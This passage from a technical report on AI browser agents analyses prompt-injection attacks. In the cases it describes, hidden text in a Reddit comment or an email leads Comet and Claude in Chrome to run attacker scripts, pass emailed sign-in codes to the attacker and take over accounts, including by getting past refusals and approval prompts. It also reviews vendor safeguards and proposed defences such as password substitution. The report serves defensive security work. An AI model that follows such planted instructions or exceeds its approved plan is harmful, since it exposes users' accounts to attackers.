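Comet did not mark which text came from the user and which came from the page, so its model had little to indicate that the hidden comment was only material for the summary. Clear marking would probably have made the attack less reliable, but the model would still have read the comment and might still have followed it. Chaikin and Sahib accept this limit and advise treating the output of any model that has read untrusted text as potentially unsafe.

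For that reason, they next propose an independent check of each action against the user's request, similar to the one Shapira and colleagues suggest. The Reddit case would be easy to check because the user wanted a summary of a page that was already open, which required no account page, login form or Gmail. If the check had stopped Comet at the account page, the attacker would not have learned the address. A request to join a forum and confirm the new account would be much harder to check, because the agent would need to open Gmail and find a code. The check would have to determine which service had sent the code and where the agent was about to enter it.

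Brave also wants the user to approve sensitive actions. For example, it says an agent should always ask right before sending an email and should never click through a warning about an insecure connection. Neither example quite fits this attack, because Comet read an email but didn't send one, and the published steps include no connection warning. The rule would work only if the vendor also counted login requests or public posts as sensitive. A prompt before the Reddit reply would have been especially useful if it had shown the text, because the user would have seen their own email address next to a code. A prompt asking whether Comet could open Gmail would have been easier to approve without thinking.

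The remaining proposal is to isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and give the agent only the permissions each task needs. In the demonstration, the summarise button started an agent that could open other sites, read email and post comments. If the button had started a tool that could only read the current page and write a summary, the hidden comment might have distorted the summary, but it could not have sent Comet to Gmail. That limit would have stopped the attack whatever the comment contained, because it does not rely on the model to recognise an injection. Firefox's AI Mode had a similar limit in early 2026.

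Isolation protects people who only want a summary by keeping the agent out of their accounts. It does much less for someone who asks an agent to sort their inbox, because the agent then needs access to the mailbox. Sign-in codes arrive there alongside messages from strangers, and any of those messages can contain instructions for the agent.

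## Claude in Chrome and email-based account recovery

Comet had to visit an account page, a login page, Gmail and Reddit to fetch one sign-in code. Attackers needed fewer steps with Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, because it has a tool for running scripts in web pages. In early August 2026, Zenity Labs published demonstrations in which a single email let an attacker take over accounts at Slack, X and Claude.ai.

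### One email and one request for a summary

The attacker's email looks like a friendly invitation to coffee, but it also contains instructions the recipient can't see. When the user opens Gmail and asks Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude reads the attacker's message with the others and follows its instructions to run a script the attacker supplied. The script waits for a code or link to arrive in the mailbox, then uses it or sends it to the attacker. Claude still writes the summary the user asked for. The researchers got past both the model's refusals and the extension's approval step.

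An attacker who sends an email already knows the victim's address, so Claude did not have to look it up as Comet did.

Zenity's *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* includes videos and describes the steps in much more detail than Brave did for Comet. But it doesn't report the success rate, the number of attempts, or which model read the email. Anthropic's models differ considerably in how well they resist prompt injection, so it is hard to tell how many users the attack would have worked on.

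### What a script adds to clicking and reading

Claude in Chrome includes several tools meant for web developers. According to an earlier analysis by Zenity Labs, it can list the requests a page makes, read the browser's log messages and run JavaScript in the open page. It also has no logged-out mode, so it can use any account the browser is logged in to.

A script is much faster than an agent that clicks, because the agent has to wait for the model after every click. A script needs the model only once, when the agent decides to run it, and can then check the mailbox repeatedly until the code arrives. In the Slack attack, the script waited for a signal from the attacker's server that the code was on its way before looking for the email.

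This speed also gives the model fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. Comet could have stopped at any of the pages it opened, but the Slack attack only required Claude to agree to run the script.

The user also sees less, because a script can request the page containing the stolen message in the background and read the response without displaying it. The attack on Claude.ai was easier to spot because the browser had to open the Claude.ai login page during a task about email.

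The third difference is that the agent can run a script on any site it opens. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside someone else's website, normally requires a flaw in that particular site. Zenity Labs therefore describe Claude's tool as a universal version of cross-site scripting. The browser treats the script as part of the page and sends the user's cookies with the script's requests to that site. The same-origin policy still stops a script on one site from reading another, but the agent can open the second site and run a script there too.

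Zenity Labs used the tool in two other attacks that needed no code or link. One copied the contents of the user's Gmail inbox to the attacker's server. The other shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker, who could then edit them. Changing the Google password would not end this access, because the attacker opens the files from their own account.

An agent can steal an emailed code without a script tool, as Comet did. Removing the tool from Claude in Chrome would therefore not prevent this kind of theft, but it would slow the attack and make more of it visible to the user and the model.

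### Three services and what they accepted as proof

All three takeovers relied on the victim's open Gmail session. The attacker did not need the victim's password for Slack, X or Claude.ai.

| | Slack | X | Claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof the service accepted | Emailed sign-in code | Emailed password reset code | Emailed sign-in link |
| Steps in the victim's browser | Send the victim's address to the attacker, find the code in Gmail and pass it on | Start the reset, find the code in Gmail and pass it on | Request the link, find it in Gmail and log in with it |
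| Steps elsewhere | Request the code and enter it | Submit the code, choose a new password and receive a session | None described |
| Would a second factor outside email have stopped it? | Yes, if the workspace required one | Probably, though the password might still have changed | Anthropic's login instructions mention none |

Slack lets people sign in with an email address and a code, so the attacker could take over the account without changing its password. The attacker's server ran a second copy of Claude in Chrome, which opened Slack's sign-in page, entered the victim's address and completed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. Slack then emailed the code to the victim. The script in the victim's browser found it and sent it to the attacker, who could enter it in any browser. Zenity points out that the attack used Claude both as the victim's misled assistant and as the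 attacker's tool.

If a workspace requires two-factor authentication, Slack also asks for a six-digit code at sign-in. Slack's *Mandatory workspace two-factor authentication* explains that administrators can require codes to come from an authenticator app rather than by text message. A code from an app on the victim's phone never reaches Gmail, so it would have stopped the takeover. A texted code would usually have stopped it too, unless the victim read text messages in the browser.

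Mandatory single sign-on would have had a similar effect, as long as nobody could sign in with the emailed code instead. A passkey would probably not have helped, because Slack offers it as an alternative to the emailed code, and an attacker can choose the code. One code also works for every workspace linked to the email address, so a victim who belongs to several could lose every one that has no further protection.

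**X.** Of the three attacks, only the one on X is a password reset. The script in the victim's browser started the reset and watched Gmail for the code. The attacker then submitted the code, chose a new password and received a logged-in session. Zenity does not make clear where each intermediate request ran. According to X's *How to reset a lost or forgotten password*, the code stays valid for 60 minutes, far longer than a script needs.

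X's *How to use two-factor authentication* explains that a user who turns on the feature needs both the password and a second proof, such as a code or a security key, to log in. This should keep out an attacker who has only reset the password. But in the demonstration, X issued a session as soon as the reset was complete. Zenity does not report trying this on an account with a second factor, so it is uncertain whether X would have asked for one at that point. Even if it had, the victim's old password might have stopped working.

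X's *About account security* describes another option, password reset protection, which makes anyone requesting a reset enter both the email address and the phone number if the account has both. This would have blocked an attacker who knew only the address. It is weaker than a second factor, though, because a phone number is not secret and may appear in the victim's own emails. X also sends an alert in its app or by email after a login from a new device.

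Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* lists two ways to log in to Claude.ai, through Google or through an emailed link, and users cannot set a password. After Claude opened the login page, the script requested the email, found the link in Gmail and used the secret inside it to log in, so nobody had to open the link. Since a script can read only the site it runs on, the researchers presumably used the tool on both Gmail and Claude.ai. Zenity writes that the attacker ends up with a session on the victim's account, but doesn't explain in its published steps how that session gets from the victim's browser to the attacker's.

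When someone opens Claude.ai's emailed login link on a different device, they get a code to enter on the device that requested the link, which would hinder an ordinary thief. The login page also checks for automated visitors. Both measures help little when the attacker's script runs in the victim's own browser, because that browser requested the link and has a history of use by a real person.

The login instructions don't mention a second factor for the Claude account, and one on the victim's Gmail account would not have helped because the victim was already logged in. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) describes a malware campaign that exploited the same weakness by copying browser cookies, which let attackers into Claude accounts without logging in. Anthropic told affected users to remove the malware, then set a new password and turn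 on two-factor authentication for the email account they used with Claude. The email changes protect against someone who has stolen the email password, but not against an agent in a mailbox that is already open.

Zenity considers the Claude.ai takeover the most damaging of the three. The attacker gets the victim's past conversations, uploaded files and any connectors the victim has authorised. Connectors link Claude to services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, so one stolen account can give access to several others.

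### How Anthropic handled the reports

Anthropic made the extension available to all paying customers on 18 December 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. Zenity Labs sent its first report nine days later.

| Date | What happened, according to Zenity Labs |
| --- | --- |
| 27 December 2025 | Zenity Labs reported that an injection could make the agent run scripts on any site |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity Labs sent a second report, on account takeover |
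| 13 January 2026 | HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, closed the second as a duplicate of the first |
| 27 January 2026 | The first report closed as "Informative", and Anthropic declared the second ineligible for its Vulnerability Disclosure Program |

When Zenity Labs published the research, they wrote that the weaknesses "persist to this day". SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched and quoted no comment from Anthropic. By then, more than six months had passed since the reports, and both the models and the extension had changed. Zenity Labs gave no date or version number for a repeat test, so it is unclear whether the original email still worked in August or whether they meant that the underlying design was the same.

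Anthropic did fix other problems in the extension. Koi Security found that the extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, including one where an attacker could run a script. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing*.

A flaw named ClaudeBleed allowed other installed extensions to give Claude any instructions. In May 2026, Anthropic limited their requests to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) reports that in July, a malicious extension could still start one of these tasks, such as reading Gmail, with a click generated by a script. Chrome's barrier for saved passwords was built to ignore such clicks, but Anthropic's extension accepted them. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task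 before Claude read anything.

These flaws came from specific mistakes in how the extension decided whom to trust. The email attack used the extension's normal abilities. That may be why Anthropic did not accept it as a vulnerability, although Zenity Labs does not report a reason.

Anthropic announced the general release of Claude in Chrome on 26 August, about three weeks after Zenity's publication. The announcement introduces new safeguards but does not mention Zenity or the script tool. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly replied to the research, and nobody has published a test of the same attack against the new release.

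### What the extension asks the user to approve

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

- **Manually approve**, formerly "Ask before acting". Claude proposes a plan that lists the sites it will use, and the user approves or changes it.
- **Automatically approve**. Claude works without a pause at every step, while a safety check reviews each action and blocks those it finds unsafe.
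- **Skip all approvals**, formerly "Act without asking". Claude does not pause, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Zenity Labs had doubts about the approved plan even before the takeover research. In one test with no attacker, they approved a plan to summarise a page, and Claude then opened Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. The guide now states that Claude will not leave the plan without permission.

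If the user wanted a summary of their email, even a plan that Claude followed strictly would have to include Gmail. The guide requires further approval for downloading files, entering sensitive information and granting authorisations, but does not list reading a message that contains a sign-in code. A prompt would have been most useful just before the script ran, if it had told the user what the script would do.

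The guide also lists actions that Claude must never take in any mode, including "Completing instructions from emails or web content", which Claude did in the demonstrations. Zenity Labs describe the safety rules in the extension's system prompt as soft boundaries, because they work only if the model follows them. A technical limit, such as removing the script tool during a summary, would apply whether or not the model followed the rules.

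### What the injection rates measure

Anthropic has published the success rates of prompt injection attacks on the extension since its first pilot. The rates have fallen substantially, but the tests have also changed.

| Published | Attacks used | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
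| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| August 2026 | The same | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026 | The same | Claude Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% |

Willison called the pilot's 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". In November, Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. An attacker can send the same email to many people. If 1.4% of injections worked and a thousand recipients asked Claude to read the message, about 14 would be affected. Real attacks could succeed more or less often than the ones in the test.

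With the safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5 let through 1.4% of attacks in the test published that month and 16.7% in the later one. Anthropic also changed its grading method and some model settings between the tests, but the stronger attacks are the most likely reason for such a large difference. When Zenity reported its attack, the latest available figure was 1.4%, which may have made the extension look safer against a skilled attacker than it was.

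Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports much better results than earlier tests and credits further training and two layers of checks. Probes scan the pages and emails that Claude reads and warn it about likely injections. A separate model, called a classifier, then compares each proposed action with the user's original request and labels it safe or unsafe. With both checks in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and Anthropic describes the few that succeeded against Fable 5 as low in severity.

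This second check is close to earlier proposals by Brave and by Shapira and colleagues. It suits Zenity's case fairly well, since summarizing recent emails gives Claude no reason to run a stranger's script. But a single script can perform many actions, so the classifier has to judge everything the script might do. Anthropic does not say whether its test included scripts or the theft of emailed codes. The results also don't apply to users who choose "Skip all approvals", because that mode has no automatic check on actions.

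### Keeping the mailbox away from the agent

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that the risk "is not zero", even though it gives a success rate below 0.08% for a set of known attack techniques against Claude Opus 4.8. It advises users to start with trusted sites and to avoid content from unknown sources. That advice is hard to apply to an inbox, because Gmail is a trusted site, but anyone who knows the address can send content to it.

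Anthropic also recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, such as those for banking, healthcare and government. To protect against Zenity's attack, the profile would have to exclude the email account, because an attacker can use it to get into the others. Keeping passwords from the model, as 1Password for Claude is designed to do, would not help, because the agent reads the code in a mailbox that is already open.

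On the day of the general release, Anthropic also gave Claude its own browser in Cowork, its product for longer tasks. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* notes that the separate browser avoids some of the risks of sharing the user's everyday sessions but does not solve prompt injection. A hostile page has no mailbox to search for codes unless the user logs in to email in that browser, for example so that Claude can summarise it.

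## Filling passwords without showing them to the model

In 2025, Browser Use kept passwords out of the model's prompts but would enter them on any site the agent could visit. Newer designs also use software other than the model to fill in passwords, but they control where the passwords can go.

A password is hard to hide from the model between filling and submission, because the DOM of an ordinary login page contains it during that time. An agent that keeps working then could read the field, change its type to reveal the characters, or take a screenshot once they are visible. Google and 1Password both offer products that fill in passwords for agents, but only 1Password explains what the agent can see before submission. A research prototype avoids the problem by never putting the real password in the page.

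### Signing in through Google Password Manager

Chrome's auto browse feature lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites in the user's browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the protections that Google's Chrome security team designed for it. When a task needs a login, Gemini asks the user for permission to sign in. If the user agrees, Chrome signs in with the login saved in Google Password Manager, and Gemini continues in the logged-in session. Parker writes that the model "does not have direct access to stored passwords".

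A user's permission for an agent to sign in to a site can last beyond the task it was given for. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome keeps a list of sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically, and the user can delete entries from it. The list saves the user from approving the same login repeatedly, but it may also allow an injection during a later task to get Gemini to sign in to a listed site without asking the user again.

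In August 2026, Google connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, another of its agents (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*). Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reported that the browser features were initially available only in the United States. Spark can work in the user's Chrome, where it can reach every site the user is signed in to and, with permission, use saved logins. It can also work in a remote browser that Google starts separately, where the task stops at a login page until the user takes over and signs in.

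### How Chrome limits the agent's sites and actions

Gemini's planning model reads web pages, so a prompt injection can mislead it. Google trains the model on known attacks and uses spotlighting, which directs the model to follow instructions from the user and the system over those on the page. Because these defenses can fail, Chrome also has checks that do not rely on the planning model.

One is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered page content, so a hidden comment cannot reach it directly. After a veto, the planning model tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. Shapira and colleagues proposed a similar check. Both checks can approve an action that fits the user's task even if a malicious page prompted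 it.

Chrome also limits which origins the agent can use. In Parker's full design, the browser keeps two lists for each session. Gemini can only read from origins on the read-only list, but it can read, click and type on those on the read-writable list. A gating function, which does not see untrusted web content, decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task. Chrome doesn't send the model content from an iframe whose origin is on neither list.

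The first version tracked only the read-writable list. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini could still read iframes from other origins.

Chrome also checks web addresses that the model writes itself. It allows only known, public ones, because an invented address can carry private data to an attacker's server. Comet sent out the password this way in Zenity's attack on the 1Password vault. The check follows a fixed rule, so persuasive text on a page can't change its result.

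Gemini also asks for confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and tries to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message. A classifier scans each page for prompt injections while the planning model works.

In an attack like Brave's on Comet, the gating function should keep Gmail out of a task about a Reddit page. If the task itself needed Gmail, protecting a sign-in code would depend on the critic, the address check and the confirmation before a message is sent.

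Google tests these defences with automatically generated hostile sites and pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches. Parker doesn't publish the success rates of the test attacks, and neither does Berschadski, who describes largely the same design eight months later.

### What Gemini can see after Chrome fills the form

Neither Parker nor Google's help page explains what Gemini can read between filling and submission. The promise about stored passwords covers the password manager's database, but once a password has been filled in, the page also contains a copy.

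*Annotated Page Content (APC)*, a document in Chromium's public code, describes a structured outline of a page's text, buttons and form fields that Chrome can pass to other software. The outline leaves out the values of password fields "unless the user has made them visible". The document does not name auto browse, but auto browse probably uses this outline, because it includes the positions and identifiers that an agent needs for clicking.

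| What an agent might try before submission | What Chromium's code and documentation suggest | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the field's value | APC omits it | Whether auto browse has another view of the page |
| Change the field's type | Chrome still removes the value | Whether the exception for visible passwords applies |
| Take a screenshot | Chrome probably covers password fields | Whether this includes passwords that someone has revealed |

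Code in Chromium (2024) removes a field's content if the field "has been" a password field. DEJAN, a secondary source, interprets this as covering any field that ever had the type "password", even if the page later turned it into a text field. An agent that saw only this outline could not have learned the Facebook password by changing the field's type, as Do Browser apparently did.

The documentation doesn't say how the exception for visible passwords applies if the agent clicks a "show password" button, or whether Chrome would treat that as something the user did. The exception is also hard to reconcile with code that removes the value of every field that used to be a password field.

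Page data in the format defined by Chromium (2023) can also include a screenshot of the tab. Lin (2026), in *[APC] Redact sensitive payment fields from screenshots using APC*, proposed covering payment fields in these screenshots. A reviewer hoped to "make all redaction work like passwords", which implies that Chrome already redacted password fields. The discussion does not cover how this works during an agent's login.

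In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test, Gemini did not reveal a masked password. That result fits this evidence, but the model could also have seen the password and refused to reveal it. Google's documents don't state whether Gemini receives masked passwords, though the code makes it likely that it does not receive them through its normal view of the page.

### 1Password's separate approval

Wang introduced 1Password's Secure Agentic Autofill on 8 October 2025 in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*. It was available in early access through Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents. The agent requests a login from 1Password, which finds a match for the user to approve or refuse. If the user approves, an encrypted channel carries the login from the user's device to a copy of the 1Password extension in the remote browser, and the extension fills it in.

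According to Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents*, the service supplies passwords and time-based one-time codes, and the user can give approval on a phone or computer. Wang writes that the agent and its model never need to see the credentials. She doesn't say whether the agent can read the page after the extension fills it in, so an agent that can read the DOM might still get the password.

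1Password for Claude, which followed in 2026, is much better documented. A login goes through these steps:

1. Claude names the site and can add a short reason. 1Password uses the request only to find matching logins and displays it as plain text, so that the request can't imitate 1Password's own interface.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the request. The user can approve the suggested login, choose another or refuse.
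3. The app sends the approved login to the 1Password extension through an encrypted channel.
4. Claude stops reading and tracking the page.
5. The extension fills in the login, submits the form and checks that the submission happened.
6. 1Password reports success or failure, and Claude starts reading the page again.

The service supports usernames, passwords and one-time passwords from vault entries of the "Login" type. According to 1Password's setup instructions, it does not support passkeys and may not work on sites that use "Sign in with Google" or similar buttons. It requires a Mac with both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions.

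Claude never receives the password, but it can see the title, username or email address, and saved websites of each approved login. The email address might be useful to an attacker who doesn't already know it, like the one in the Reddit attack on Comet.

The user first has to connect the Claude desktop app to 1Password, which checks the app's digital signature to confirm that Anthropic published it. Each session with the agent gets its own keys, and a login the user approved for one session is not available to another. The extension keeps approved logins encrypted in memory until the task ends or the browser closes, for nine hours at most.

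The extension fills in a login only on a page that matches the websites saved with that login. If a careless user approved the request on a page like the fake Amazon login in Malla and Siby's experiment, the extension still would not fill in the password.

### The pause between filling and submission

In its security documentation, 1Password calls the fill "the one moment where credentials actually exist in the page". The agent "sleeps" during the fill, so it should not be able to read the DOM, change the field's type or take a screenshot. After a successful login, the form is gone before Claude can read the page again. If the submission fails, 1Password clears every field it filled before the agent resumes.

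This is a clear answer, but it depends on both 1Password's software, which controls the filling, and Claude's, which has to stop reading the page in the meantime. 1Password does not explain whether anything would prevent a faulty or compromised Claude extension from reading the page during that pause. It lists trust in the Claude app among the risks it accepts, though the user must still approve every release of a login.

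Scripts on the page also keep running during the pause. 1Password acknowledges that they can get the login after submission, and they can generally read a filled field before submission too. These scripts include the site's own and those of any company whose code the site loads.

If an injection got Claude to start a script on a login page before it asked for the password, the script might still be running when 1Password filled the form. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome used a similar script to watch Gmail. Nobody appears to have tested this on a login page, and Anthropic's safeguards might block the script. But 1Password's description of the pause covers only what the agent does, so it doesn't rule this out.

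### Why approval should appear outside the page

1Password had already learned that a click inside a web page is weak evidence of consent. Its extension normally shows a menu of logins on the page, next to the form. In a clickjacking attack, a malicious page hides or disguises that menu so that the user clicks it unknowingly. For example, the user may think they are closing a cookie notice when their click actually fills in their data.

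In an advisory of August 2025, 1Password set out what a misdirected click could do:

| Type of item | Could a hidden menu trigger filling without an alert? | Where could the data end up? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit card | No | Not applicable |
| Name, address and other personal details | Yes | Any malicious website |
| Login or one-time password | Yes | Only a website saved with the item |
| Passkey | Yes | Only a website the passkey belongs to |

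Each click could expose at most one item. To steal a login, the attacker also needed control of a page on the matching site. But by default, 1Password also offers a login on other subdomains of the same site, so a weakness on a company's support pages could expose the password for its main login page. Users can restrict a login to the exact host name, but some legitimate sites then stop working properly.

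Credit cards were safe because the browser itself displayed the confirmation, which the page could not cover. 1Password prototyped other defences and studied those of its competitors. Attackers could bypass many of these defences, and some of the defences broke ordinary websites. The company concluded that no comprehensive technical fix existed and offered the same kind of confirmation for other items through the "Ask before filling" setting. It advised against turning autofill off because people who paste passwords by hand lose the check that protects them from phishing sites.

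Browser agents make the problem worse because one that follows planted instructions can click the menu itself, so an attacker doesn't need to disguise anything. Comet apparently did something like this in the takeover of the 1Password account.

1Password's Agentic Mode removes the menu and the extension's other controls from the tab while the agent controls the browser. Approval moves to the desktop app, where neither the page nor an agent confined to the browser can click. The mode starts whenever Claude takes control of the browser, even if the user has never connected 1Password to Claude. An agent that controls the whole desktop could give the approval itself, unless it requires a fingerprint or something else the agent can't supply.

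Approval through a prompt in a separate app still depends on the user paying attention. Someone who has just asked Claude to check an order will expect a request for the shop's password and will probably approve it. That is fine if the agent is on the right site and doing the right task. If an injection has already changed the task, the user approves a login to the right site for the wrong task, and the prompt shows only the agent's own explanation of why it needs the login.

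### A false password in the page

With the placeholder password that Stock and Johns proposed, the agent doesn't need to stop viewing the page during login. Browser extensions cannot swap the placeholder for the real password, so *Passwords Are Meant to Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) modifies the browser itself.

Suppose the saved Facebook password is again "teal-Otter-58". The password manager fills the login form with a random string. When the user submits the form, the browser checks the destination, then replaces the random string with "teal-Otter-58" before sending the form to Facebook.

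Gautam and colleagues wanted to protect passwords from several kinds of attacker. Some are just careless, such as tracking scripts that collect whatever is on the page. An earlier study that the researchers cite found trackers collecting passwords on at least 2% to 3% of 100,000 popular websites. Others are malicious scripts that can read and change the whole page, extensions that can read outgoing requests, phishing sites, and attackers on the network. The researchers did not consider a compromised browser or operating system, or the theft of a logged-in session.

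They also did not cover browser agents. An agent that reads the DOM sees much the same content as a script on the page, so the results for malicious scripts are the most relevant.

### Five designs and the choice between them

The researchers compared five ways of keeping the password from these attackers:

| Design | Malicious scripts on the page | Extensions that read requests | What has to change |
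| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manager proves to the site that it knows the password without sending it | Stopped | Stopped | Every website |
| The browser stops scripts from reading the password field | Not stopped | Not stopped | The browser |
| A script in the page swaps the false password for the real one | Partly stopped | Not stopped | Only the password manager |
| The browser swaps the password while preparing the form data | Stopped | Not stopped | The browser and the manager |
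| The browser's network code swaps the password just before sending | Stopped | Stopped | The browser and the manager |

The first design in the table uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to log in without revealing anything an eavesdropper could reuse. Even a phishing site would get no information from it. But most websites haven't adopted methods of this kind, though they have been available for decades.

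A malicious script could get around an unreadable password field, which seems simpler, by covering it with a lookalike field and reading whatever is entered there. If a script in the page swaps in the real password, the password has to be in the page briefly, and an attacker's script might run at that moment.

The last two designs both keep the real password out of the page but swap it in at different times. If the browser swaps it in while preparing the form data, extensions with permission to read requests can still see it. In 2022, the researchers collected 101,414 extensions from the Chrome Web Store and found 4,169 with that permission for every website. Of these, 1,410 could not run scripts in every page, so reading requests was their main way to get a password.

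Gautam and colleagues therefore make the swap in the network code, after the last point at which extensions can read the request. This is harder to build because it changes a more protected part of the browser, but it requires nothing from websites, and users log in as before.

### How the prototype performed

The researchers built the design into Firefox 107 and the password manager Bitwarden. They attacked it with a script that copied the password field and with an extension that recorded outgoing requests, first on a test page and then on the login pages of the ten most popular sites. Both attacks got only the false password. When the swap was made in the page or in the form data instead, the extension stole the real password.

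To test whether the design would break ordinary logins, the researchers found 573 distinct login pages on the 1,000 most popular websites. A program submitted a login on each page from both normal Firefox and the modified version, and the researchers compared what the two browsers sent. The login details were identical in 554 cases, or 97%.

Eleven other sites calculated a check value from the false password, and that value no longer matched after the browser swapped in the real password. Seven hashed or encoded the false password, so the browser couldn't find it in the request. The paper doesn't account for the one remaining site. The researchers had no accounts on these websites, so the test shows that the browser sent the right data, not that 554 logins succeeded.

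On incompatible sites, a password manager could go back to filling in the real password. That would avoid broken logins, but an agent could read the password there, as it can today. The swap took about 0.44 seconds on average, roughly a tenth of the total request time.

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to make the website display the real password. Suppose a site repeats the username in an error message after a failed login. A malicious script could rename the password field "username", so the browser sends the real password under that name and the site displays it on the next page. Gautam and colleagues call this a reflection attack.

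The browser prevents this by making the swap only if the field's name and the destination's origin match what the password manager specified. A stricter manager could store the exact address each login form should be sent to. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) also requires the manager to refuse the swap in iframes, over insecure connections, and when the false password appears in a web address.

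### What an agent would gain from a false password

If Do Browser had worked in such a browser, it could still have unmasked the password field on Facebook and sent the contents to the researchers' server, but they would have received a random string. Entering that string at Facebook from another computer would fail, because only the user's browser can match it to the real password. If the agent typed the string into a fake login page, the page's origin would not match Facebook's, so the browser would send the string unchanged.

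The defence therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent reads the DOM, takes screenshots or resists injections. Gautam and colleagues also suggest that the browser could treat a false password on its way to the wrong destination as a sign of attempted theft. They didn't build this, and an attacker who recognised the string as false would not send it.

Some agents have more access than a page script. Claude in Chrome, for example, can list the requests a page makes. It could see either the false password or the real one, depending on where in the browser that list comes from. The researchers tested only an extension that used the normal interface for reading requests.

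Substitution also doesn't stop an agent from using the password on the correct site. In Zenity's takeover of the 1Password account, a modified browser would have supplied the real current password on submission, and the password change would have gone through without the attacker learning the old password.

Passwords that the user types or pastes remain exposed, because no password manager has replaced them with false ones. An attacker could exploit this by altering the false password that a manager fills in, so that the login keeps failing. The user might then type the real password, or paste it into the chat with the agent, where the model would see it.

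The main obstacle to adoption is that browser makers must change their browsers first. Older versions of Firefox, Safari and Internet Explorer let extensions change the body of a request, but their makers removed this ability, and requests to add it have gone unanswered for about a decade. Gautam and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on the prototype. Many of the Firefox developers they consulted initially thought it would require changes throughout the code. They hoped to get it into Firefox, but their 2025 paper still describes a modified copy of the browser.

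### What passkeys remove and what they leave open

A passkey replaces the password. When the user creates one, their device generates a private key and a linked public key, and gives the public key to the website. At each login, the site sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the private key, which never enters the page, and the site checks the signature.

When a login uses a passkey, an agent that reads the page finds no password to steal. A fake login page like the one in LoginTrap gets nothing useful either, because a passkey works only on the site it belongs to. 1Password explains in its clickjacking advisory that even an attacker who has compromised that site can steal only a signature that works once.

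Using a passkey still requires someone's consent, and software can do a poor job of getting it. The same advisory lists passkeys among the items that a disguised click could trigger without an alert. An agent might also be able to start a passkey login with a click, if the password manager doesn't ask for a fingerprint or a similar check. The agent would then be logged in to the account, although the attacker would not get the private key.

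Malicious extensions can also replace the public key when a user creates a passkey, so that the website links the attacker's key to the user's account. Gautam and colleagues extended their work to this problem in 2025. Their second defence gives the website and the user's device a private channel through the browser that neither page scripts nor extensions can read. It needs no new devices, but each website has to change two or three lines of server code. They built it into Firefox and report that it protected against both kinds of attacker.

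If a site also accepts emailed codes, as Slack does, a passkey makes the account more secure only if the user can turn off that weaker method. 1Password for Claude doesn't support passkeys, so someone who wants Claude to log in for them has a reason to keep a password.

### Open accounts and readable mailboxes

All of these designs protect the login, but afterward the agent is signed in to the account. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk. Its guarantees end once the session exists, and the agent's own safeguards then have to prevent misuse. Google likewise warns that auto browse can use any site the user is already signed in to. An injection that reaches the agent on such a site can make it change settings or share files without needing a password.

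None of these protections stops an agent from reading a sign-in code in Gmail. The code is ordinary text in an email, so Chromium has no password field to redact. It isn't in the 1Password vault, so no approval prompt appears, and a browser that swaps passwords has no password to replace. Logging in to Gmail with a passkey doesn't prevent this either, because the agent can read the code once the mailbox is open.

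## Which browser states open which routes

An attacker whose text reaches an agent can use only what the browser holds or can access at that moment. The table sorts the documented cases by this browser state.

Each row assumes a browser in the named state only, with an agent that can read pages, click, type and move between sites. The last row also assumes whichever other state the route needs, because a script tool holds no credentials. "Demonstrated" means that researchers got an agent to follow the route with planted text or a false page. "Possible" means that the route follows from how browsers, password managers and websites work, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it from that state. "Closed" means that the browser lacks something the route needs. A model's refusal doesn't count as closed, because different wording may get past it.

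| State | Reading a filled password | Unmasking it | Entering it on a false site | Opening the vault | Passing on a code | Changing the password or recovery address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No credentials | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| A password in the instructions | Possible, once the agent has typed it | Possible, once the agent has typed it | Demonstrated: Browser Use, LoginTrap | Closed at 1Password without the Secret Key | Possible, if it is the mailbox password | Possible, after logging in |
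| Saved passwords that fill automatically | Possible | Demonstrated: Do Browser and Facebook | Possible, if the agent reads the password first | Possible, if the browser has saved the vault's password | Possible, by logging in to the mailbox | Possible, after logging in |
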